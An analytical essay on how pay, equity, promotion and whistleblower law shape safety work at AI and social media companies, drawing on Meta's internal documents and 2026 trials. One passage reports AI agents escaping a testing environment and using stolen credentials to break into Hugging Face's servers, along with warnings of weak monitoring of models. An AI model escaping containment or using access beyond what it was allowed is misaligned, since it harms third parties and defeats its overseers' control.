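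There is little evidence from companies whose main business is AI models. For OpenAI, it is little more than leogao's account of who gets promotions and resources. OpenAI's targets for ChatGPT's user numbers show what executives want, but not how they grade a safety researcher. Even less is public about promotion at Anthropic and xAI. The second premise therefore has reasonable support for product teams at Google and Meta, but is mostly an inference for the other frontier AI companies.

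### Three objections

Many researchers accept less pay or a lower rank to do work they value. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested. This is a good objection to the strong form of the first premise, and Holmström and Milgrom allow for it in their model by assuming that people enjoy some of their work. The objection is weaker for product staff, because the people who care most about safety may well choose safety jobs, leaving others to settle hundreds of details in the product.

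Safety research also brings prestige. A researcher who publishes an important paper on deceptive models becomes known to universities and rival companies, so Holmström's reasoning about reputation works in favour of safety. But it also suggests that people will prefer publishable research to safety work that outsiders never hear about, such as spending three weeks checking how a homework assistant responds to distressed teenagers.

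The third objection is that a failed launch can ruin a career, which should make managers careful. Holmström shows how this fear arises. Suppose half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers succeed with 80% of their projects and the rest with 40%. After one success, the chance that a manager is talented rises from 50% to 67%. After one failure, it falls to 25%. Success comes 60% of the time, so on average a project leaves a manager's reputation unchanged. A manager who dislikes risk gains nothing from the gamble, and may tell her superiors that she has found no project worth trying.

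Career concerns can thus make managers more cautious than their company would like, but the failures they fear are those that others will notice and blame on them. *Embracing Risk* contrasts a fault that stops profile pictures from loading with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and supports shutting down the whole service to deal with the second. A manager responsible for that second fault would have much more to fear than one whose feature slightly worsened the sleep of millions of teenagers, especially if researchers took five years to detect the effect. The second premise is therefore more plausible for harm that is slow or hard to trace than for sudden failures that become news.

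### Scoring safety or making it a condition of release

A company that wants more safety work can give it more weight in reviews. In the 40-hour example, an employee who cares only about her score does no safety work if it earns 0.9 points an hour. If it earns 1.1 points, she spends all 40 hours on it and nobody prepares the launch. Real employees would not switch so abruptly, but the company still has to choose roughly the right reward for something it measures badly. If it rewards people for the number of faults they report, they may report many trivial ones.

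Scoring this work could also weaken the concern that led some people to do it unpaid. In an experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci paid some students, but not others, to solve interesting puzzles. When the payments stopped, the students who had been paid spent less of their free time on the puzzles. Researchers still dispute how often this happens outside the laboratory.

Instead of rewarding safety work, a company can make it a condition of release. Holmström and Milgrom argue that employers use rules in place of rewards when performance is hard to measure. If a product cannot launch without 12 hours of testing, even an employee who cares only about her performance review will do the testing. But she will stop after 12 hours, even if another hour would have revealed the worst fault.

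Google has used such a condition for reliability. A product team first sets a target, such as answering 99.999% of requests successfully over three months. The remaining 0.001% is its "error budget", the share of requests that may fail in that period. A fault that causes 0.0002% of requests to fail uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers can release new features until they use up the budget. Releases then stop and the team works on reliability. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* states that the halt is not a punishment.

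Under this arrangement, developers themselves ask for more testing when the budget is nearly gone, because another fault would block their next launch. Managers do not have to guess how many failures each engineer prevented. But if developers keep writing features while releases are halted, the changes pile up, and some of them break when releases resume, as Google Cloud (2018) warned.

Google's engineers also note that the method works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches, and that a team struggling to launch can choose a looser target. The method is harder to apply to safety, because no monitoring system can count slow harms the way it counts failed requests. A company could still set conditions it can test before release, such as a limit on how often the study assistant mishandles talk of suicide in very long conversations.

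A company can strengthen a release condition by following Holmström and Milgrom's advice on dividing up jobs. They recommend giving the hardest-to-measure tasks to one employee and the easiest to another, so that the company can reward the second strongly without distorting the work of the first. The people who test the study assistant, then, should not earn bonuses for launching it. The division can never be complete, because product engineers still make many small choices that no tester sees. Holmström and Milgrom also acknowledge that an employer may be unable to separate speed from care within a single task.

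Meta's product teams used to need approval from risk reviewers before they could send an update to billions of users. In 2025, Meta planned to loosen this condition by automating up to 90% of these risk assessments, according to internal documents that Allyn and Bond describe. In most cases, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, receive an instant decision and confirm for itself that it had met any requirements. Krieger warned that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

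Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them, though the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if humans checked the decisions. A condition can also restrain safety staff. Meta's revenue guardrail, for example, limited how much revenue a safety team's actions could cost the company.

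Regulation helped create these reviews and may preserve some of them. Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Meta to review products for privacy. Users in the European Union may be less affected by the 2025 change, because Meta told staff that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data there. EU law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly.

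## Company shares, silence and the cost of objecting

At a fast-growing AI company, an employee's shares may be worth far more than her salary and bonus together. The shares give her a reason to stay, to avoid criticising the company in public and to oppose decisions that would lower its value.

### How shares tie staff to the company

A new employee usually receives a grant, a promise of shares that vest over several years. Often none vest in the first few months. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told Mills that this initial period lasts six months there.

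Suppose an engineer joins with a share grant worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she forfeits the unvested three-quarters. Those shares are worth $1.5 million if the share price has not changed and $4.5 million if it has tripled, even though nobody decided to raise her pay.

Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because they have no public market. Many companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides who may sell and how much. In February 2024, OpenAI employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Hunt (2026), in *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up*, put an August 2026 OpenAI tender offer at $7 billion.

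After a company lists on the stock market, staff can sell their shares to anyone, usually after a waiting period of up to six months. They can also see every day what their shares are worth. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. For an employee who owned a millionth of the company, a holding worth about $1.76 million would have fallen in value by several hundred thousand dollars.

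Pay varies widely between companies, and between ordinary staff and a few researchers. Meta reported that its median employee received about $417,000 in 2024, including shares. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, though a few huge awards can raise an average considerably. Competition for talent that year pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

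Even a large holding gives an employee little reason to rush any one product. If she owns $2 million of a company worth $1 trillion, and a six-week delay to a study assistant costs the company $2 million, her part of the loss is $4. Her next promotion matters far more. But if the company paused its most capable models and the share price fell by 20%, she would lose $400,000. Equity therefore matters most in decisions big enough to change the value of the whole company, including those that bear most on catastrophic risk.

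### The "superstakeholder" argument

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predicted that listed companies would gradually abandon their social aims, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a company with a clean factory and make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder who owns 100 of the company's million shares may dislike pollution, but her decision will not settle the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and sells to the bidder. If enough others do the same, the bidder gains control. Directors who foresee this may start polluting first to keep control.

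OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent such drift by giving investors little power over their boards. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies paid staff and large suppliers partly in equity, since young companies have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profit, as shareholders do, but also provide things the company cannot do without. OpenAI could survive losing an unhappy investor much more easily than losing its researchers or Microsoft's computing power.

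Employees often have a reason to resist the pursuit of profit, because it can lead to lower wages or layoffs. The chapter argues that AI researchers lack this reason, since rivals would hire them at once. Its main evidence is that in November 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive.

Those employees had money at stake, because investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of their shares. But they may also have trusted Altman, thought the board incompetent or followed their colleagues, and the chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. Its case that staff have power is stronger than its case that they will use that power for profit. Employees who can force a board to reverse a decision could also do so for safety reasons.

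The companies have also changed since the chapter appeared. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026, so a shortage of cash no longer explains why it pays people in shares. It now also has ordinary public shareholders, whom the chapter considered almost no threat while the company was private. Its staff are still powerful, since employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

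### Changed people or different people

If a company becomes less cautious as it grows, its incentives may have made its staff less cautious, or it may have hired people who were already less cautious, which is a selection effect.

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company where selection could explain a great deal. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most early staff came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good it can. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained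 true to its vision of keeping "safety and humans at the center".

Growth on that scale can transform a company even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 80 of the first 100 employees joined mainly because they were worried about AI, and only one in five of the next 4,900 did. The worried share of the staff falls from 80% to about 21%, even if all of the original 80 stay and remain just as worried.

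A researcher could separate the effects of incentives and selection by asking the same employees the same questions every year. If their concern faded as their shares gained value, incentives would be the more likely cause. If their concern held steady but each new group of recruits was less concerned than the last, selection would be more likely. Nolan's interviews cannot distinguish between the two, because people who remember a small company of like-minded colleagues would notice a change in either case.

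Paying staff less in shares might help if equity is changing their judgement, but a company that has hired the wrong people needs to recruit differently. In practice the two problems overlap, because very high pay attracts people who care about money, and the staff who worry most may resign.

Safety work can also weaken when neither the people nor their pay has changed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which executives favour a safety team at first, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows and gradually cut its funding. Some team members speak out, and the company disbands the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer saw versions of this at Meta, Google and then OpenAI. In this account, the important incentives are those of the executives who set the budget, and the safety staff may be as committed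 as ever.

### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which is the clearest recent case of someone accepting a financial loss in order to object. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. In the post announcing his resignation, he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views on X within days.

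Other AI researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety before Coxon, but they did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. That is a reason to ask about his motives, but warning that the whole industry may cause human extinction seems a poor way to raise the value of OpenAI.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct, and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pressing ahead. His testimony is evidence that he sincerely expects competition to lead Anthropic to compromise safety, and that at least one employee would give up shares over this concern, but not that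 the company had already put profit before safety.

One resignation also cannot show how many people stayed because of their shares, since an employee who decides that her objections are not worth giving up $4 million does not usually say so publicly.

### Non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI

Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested shares, which most people would regard as pay they had already earned, if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. This is a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company. The promise had no time limit, and the agreement also forbade employees to reveal that it existed.

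OpenAI's terms gave former employees a financial reason to stay silent, because they could keep their shares only by promising never to criticise the company. Ordinary vesting does not have this effect, since an employee who resigns before her shares vest loses the same amount whether or not she criticises the company afterwards. A secrecy clause hid OpenAI's arrangement, so the public could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed the agreement.

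Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who said he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, left without signing the company's exit papers. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed their terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision on equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees it would not enforce the clause, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns.

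In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. In *The Open Letter*, CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University that studies the safety of machine intelligence, called the letter's focus on legal matters disappointing. It wanted the signatories to warn about bias, misinformation and loss of control instead of "a piece of paper they signed". But people bound by these agreements may be unable to give those warnings until the legal question is settled.

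Confidentiality rules remained after the non-disparagement clause ended. They legitimately protect trade secrets, users' data and details of dangerous models that could help criminals, but they can also cover information that the public needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said that he had written a memo about poor security at the company, and had earlier refused to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after Aschenbrenner gave his account, but warned that his account was only one side of the story.

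### Three dismissals in October 2026

A larger dispute of the same kind followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

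OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

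Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. According to ABC News, Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of its short-term business interests.

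In a four-page joint letter, they denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model, Astra. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. The fact that they could publish the letter suggests that they were not bound by agreements like those of 2024.

According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). A company with valuable secrets has reason to worry when staff use disappearing messages to talk to outsiders. But many people who care about security use them routinely, and the researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential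 information to anyone outside the company.

The public evidence fits either a breach of the rules or a company using its rules to remove people who had become inconvenient, so it only weakly supports the claim that OpenAI punishes concern about safety. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know what the three shared and whether OpenAI has dismissed people who shared similar material for other purposes. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman much the same questions on 29 October, and asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

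Their letter also cites the New York Times as reporting that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If so, employees were able to object internally, but their objection was ineffective.

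The dismissals may discourage other staff whichever account is true, because colleagues cannot easily tell where the limits are. Suppose an employee with $3 million of unvested shares thinks that speaking to an outside evaluator adds five percentage points to her chance of losing her job. The expected cost to her is $150,000, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. If dismissed, she would also lose access to the models and documents, so she could no longer check whether the danger was getting worse. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

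### When staff changed an executive's plans

Employees have sometimes made a company's leaders back down. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. (A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.) The group had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some OpenAI employees saw the money as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, although Brockman had said he gave it in a personal capacity.

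*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to show how the company handled the dispute. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft of a blog post on the company's political position. The published version included the statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

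The staff thus obtained a public statement and may have kept $25 million out of a political campaign, though it is less certain how much of this was their doing. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the super PAC, Leading the Future, had expected the money in the first quarter, so it was already late when Brockman wrote to staff in June. Brockman did not ask for the first $25 million back, and the super PAC also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

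In July 2026, a group of OpenAI employees went further and said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. This was a public break with Brockman, an executive of their own company, and the alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his change of plan. But the Brockmans' first donation was about 125 times as large, so the employees' influence depended much more on their value to the company than on their money.

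An earlier petition had a larger effect on a company's business. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The petition changed Google's policy for almost seven years but gave staff no lasting power over it, and Google removed the pledge in February 2025.

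These cases count against the premise that nothing inside a company offsets the pursuit of profit. They also show that staff can use the power described in the superstakeholder argument to resist that pursuit. This power belongs mostly to people who are hard to replace. International Business Times describes elite researchers who can negotiate favourable vesting and unusual freedom to speak in public, advantages that a junior product manager lacks.

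Equity may make objecting easier once staff have sold some of it. A researcher with $5 million in the bank can afford to resign, while a colleague whose $5 million has not vested has a strong reason to stay. Tender offers and stock market listings therefore reduce the financial pressure to stay for long-serving employees, but not for recent ones. The cases are weaker evidence about whether staff could delay a profitable model, because Brockman's donation was his own money and cancelling it cost OpenAI nothing.

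### What whistleblower law protects

Employers in the United States can fire most employees at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid firing employees for certain reports of wrongdoing. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, was written for the companies discussed here. The EU's AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019, which from August 2026 also covers reports of breaches of the Act.

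| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
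| US securities law | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Suspected fraud on investors and other breaches of securities law | The Commission |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule matters in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the company gives a different reason for the dismissal.

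The California law leaves out many people and many kinds of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would not cover a product manager who reports that a study assistant makes teenagers dependent on it, because her job does not involve assessing catastrophic risk and dependence does not meet the definition. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

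SB 53's list of people an employee may report to also leaves out outside evaluators. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for the way he spoke to METR, the law might not help him unless he had raised the same danger with a superior or a public authority. The EU directive is broader, since it can protect someone who goes to the public about an imminent danger, or after the authorities have failed to act in time. But it protects reports of breaches, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any rule. Many of the relevant employees also work in California, where they would struggle to rely on EU law.

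Federal law has a similar gap. An Anthropic employee could report that the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but evidence that the model was dangerous would not be enough without evidence of deception. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who tell the government or their employer about dangers from AI. Congress did not pass it that year.

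None of these laws would have preserved Coxon's shares. He resigned voluntarily, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law.

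## What internal documents and trials show about social media companies

Outsiders know more about decisions inside Meta than inside any AI company, because employees have leaked its documents and lawsuits have forced it to hand over many more. Some of these files record what staff knew about a harm, what Meta would have had to give up to reduce it, and why the company held back.

### The 2018 ranking change and the Haugen disclosures

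In January 2018 Facebook changed the formula that decides which posts a user sees first. It gave more weight to posts that friends were likely to comment on or share, interactions the company called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said he expected the change to make people spend less time on Facebook but find that time more worthwhile. Company researchers later warned that the formula also rewarded angry and divisive posts, which attract many comments.

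The public learned of those warnings in 2021 from Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The documents included research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Haugen accused the company of knowing how to make its products safer for children but choosing not to for the sake of profit. Zuckerberg replied that the company constantly used research to improve its products. The newspaper's reports preceded a lawsuit against Meta by 29 states in 2023 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

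### Advertisements for scams

In late 2024, Meta staff projected that about 10% of the company's revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them every day. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed these figures from internal documents in November 2025. He and his colleague Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta, and The Pulitzer Prizes published the winning stories in full.

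Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. The true share may therefore be well below 10%, but even a third of the estimate would be more than $5 billion a year.

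Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems judged fraud to be at least 95% certain. Suppose the systems examine 100 advertisers and correctly estimate a 90% chance of fraud for each. Banning them all would stop about 90 fraudsters and wrongly expel about 10 honest businesses. Under Meta's rule, all 100 could stay. A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, but it leaves people who click on the fraudsters' ads at risk of being cheated.

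Concern for honest businesses is a weaker explanation of how Meta treated repeat offenders. Meta could flag a small advertiser at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before blocking it, while some of its "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Large accounts run more advertisements and so collect more strikes, which may explain part of the gap.

In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters who fell below the 95% threshold more to win ad auctions. The higher price drove some away, and Meta collected more from those who stayed. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, Meta gave up some money to reduce fraud, though probably less than it would have lost by banning the same advertisers.

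### Weighing fines against revenue

The most direct evidence about motive is a comparison that Meta staff made in November 2024. They calculated that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a famous person or brand. They wrote that this sum almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Another internal document anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. At that rate, Meta would have earned $7 billion from these advertisements in a year and kept $6 billion after paying the maximum penalty.

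The comparison overstates what Meta would have lost by removing the advertisements, because other advertisers would have bought many of the empty slots. It also omits the victims' losses. A fraudster who spends $1 on advertising stays in business only by taking more than $1 from the people who respond, so the public probably lost more than the $7 billion a year that Meta earned, and a $1 billion penalty would have covered less than a seventh of one year's losses.

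According to the same November document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to, and not to adopt stricter checks on advertisers voluntarily. Stone denied that this was company policy. But executives presented a similar plan to Zuckerberg in October 2024, which avoided a rapid crackdown and concentrated on countries where Meta feared regulators would soon act. After the meeting, executives aimed to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. If Reuters described the plan correctly, the threat of regulation protected users mainly in countries whose regulators were ready to act.

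### The revenue guardrail

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million of the $90 billion it took in. The manager in charge urged caution, writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

The team's $135 million limit was about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned in half a year from the legally riskier scam advertisements. If nobody else had bought the empty slots, the team would have reached its limit after removing that share of the advertisements, measured by revenue.

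Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's own targets partly support this, because cutting banned advertisements from 10.1% to 7.3% of revenue would remove 2.8% of revenue, nearly 19 times the 0.15% allowed. The targets and the 0.15% figure could both be right if other advertisers bought most of the vacated slots, if the limit applied to only part of Meta's work against fraud, or if managers were willing to exceed it.

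Meta's guardrail counted the revenue lost by correctly removing fraudsters as well as the revenue lost to mistaken blocks. Most companies would set some limit, because a team that could block advertisers without one might ruin honest businesses. But a limit designed only to protect honest businesses would have counted only the revenue lost to mistaken blocks.

### The team that halved banned advertising from China

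The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram in China, but Chinese companies may advertise on them to foreigners. These companies spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

In April 2024, staff warned leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed "significant investment to reduce growing harm". Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of the year the banned share of sales fell from 19% to 9%. Late in 2024 the team was asked to pause its work, which a document attributed to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. At 2024 sales, ten percentage points were worth about $1.8 billion a year.

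Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. He also said Zuckerberg had not ordered the team disbanded and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did.

The case shows that Meta knew of the harm and had a method that worked. Competition does not convincingly explain why Meta abandoned it, because consultants Meta hired found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google checked their identities thoroughly. The reason for disbanding the team is less certain, but staff recorded a reason for a related decision in May 2025. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies whose accounts were running many banned advertisements, a colleague answered that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Neither employee was the executive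 who disbanded the team.

### Teenagers, notifications and time spent

Lawsuits have revealed similar choices about engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes a Meta presentation from May 2020 that called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens". A diagram in the presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. In an August 2022 presentation, which Meta submitted as evidence, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it late at night, when it probably displaced sleep.

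The judge also found that Instagram recommended children's accounts to sexual predators when its algorithms predicted that this would increase engagement. In June 2019, Meta staff found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. These findings don't suggest that anyone at Meta wanted this. A system that recommends whatever a user is likely to engage with will also do so for predators unless someone prevents it.

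Meta paid people to look for harm, and a company that never looked would have had no internal research on harm for a court to read. This makes such research awkward as evidence. If juries treat it mainly as proof of guilt, companies may do less of it.

### Arturo Béjar's testimony

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Meta from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study the well-being of teenagers on Instagram. In August 2026 he was the first witness when the states' 2023 case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. He testified that Zuckerberg had created a culture in which child safety came second to growth and engagement, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026).

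Béjar said that product designs changed only when Zuckerberg ordered it. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he told the court. If that is right, slow progress on safety reflects the chief executive's priorities more than technical difficulty. Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes, so he could not easily blame fear that investors would dismiss him.

Béjar called a tool that encourages users to take a break "designed to fail", because it was off by default and its reminders were easy to ignore. A week later, the states' lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about the same tool and accused him of promoting it in public although very few teenagers used it (Michigan Public, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Béjar also said that Meta could identify potentially millions of users who might be under 13,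 but followed a "don't ask, don't tell" policy because this would raise profits in the long run.

Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that Meta employed hundreds of people to work on safety, some of whom he considered well qualified. He also agreed that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period at the company and had lacked access to some of its resources. Mosseri defended Meta's record on child safety and privacy. Meta maintained that its actions had always been reasonable and lawful in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which Meta and the states filed together.

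Béjar is a committed critic who has testified against Meta in four trials, and he is a better witness to how its products worked than to what Zuckerberg was thinking. After him, jurors heard recorded testimony from Elena Davis, a Meta researcher who had not campaigned against the company. She read from her own report that Meta could change Facebook to have "less potential to be habit-forming". Meta therefore knew of a safer option, though her statement does not establish what it would have cost.

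### Verdicts, orders and a settlement in 2026

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors held Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

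The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and imposed a $375 million penalty. It based the amount on an estimate of how many people under 18 in the state had used Meta's platforms but would have stayed away if they had been properly informed of the alleged risks. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. The state had asked for roughly $2.1 billion, and Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

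In August, after a second phase without a jury, the judge in the New Mexico case found that Meta's products harmed a significant number of people in the state. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for remedies and to change Facebook and Instagram under court supervision for five years. He found that Meta contributed to a crisis, not that it was the only cause, and noted that genes, family, neighbourhood and many other things also affect mental health.

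On 26 August, in the second week of the Oakland trial, Meta settled with the states before the jury reached a verdict, while denying the allegations. Both sides had reasons to settle that have little to do with guilt. Meta faced claims of roughly $200 billion from the four states at trial, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, and the states might have won nothing. The trial's exhibits and testimony are therefore better evidence of what Meta did than the settlement, which shows what it would pay to end the case.

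Published totals for Meta's settlement vary because part of the money is conditional. Meta put the fixed payments at about $12.7 billion over ten years, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Meta agrees to $16.68 billion settlement over claims its platforms harmed children* (2026). Meta would pay another $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopted similar measures and made matching payments. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion, and a separate agreement with Texas at more than $1 billion.

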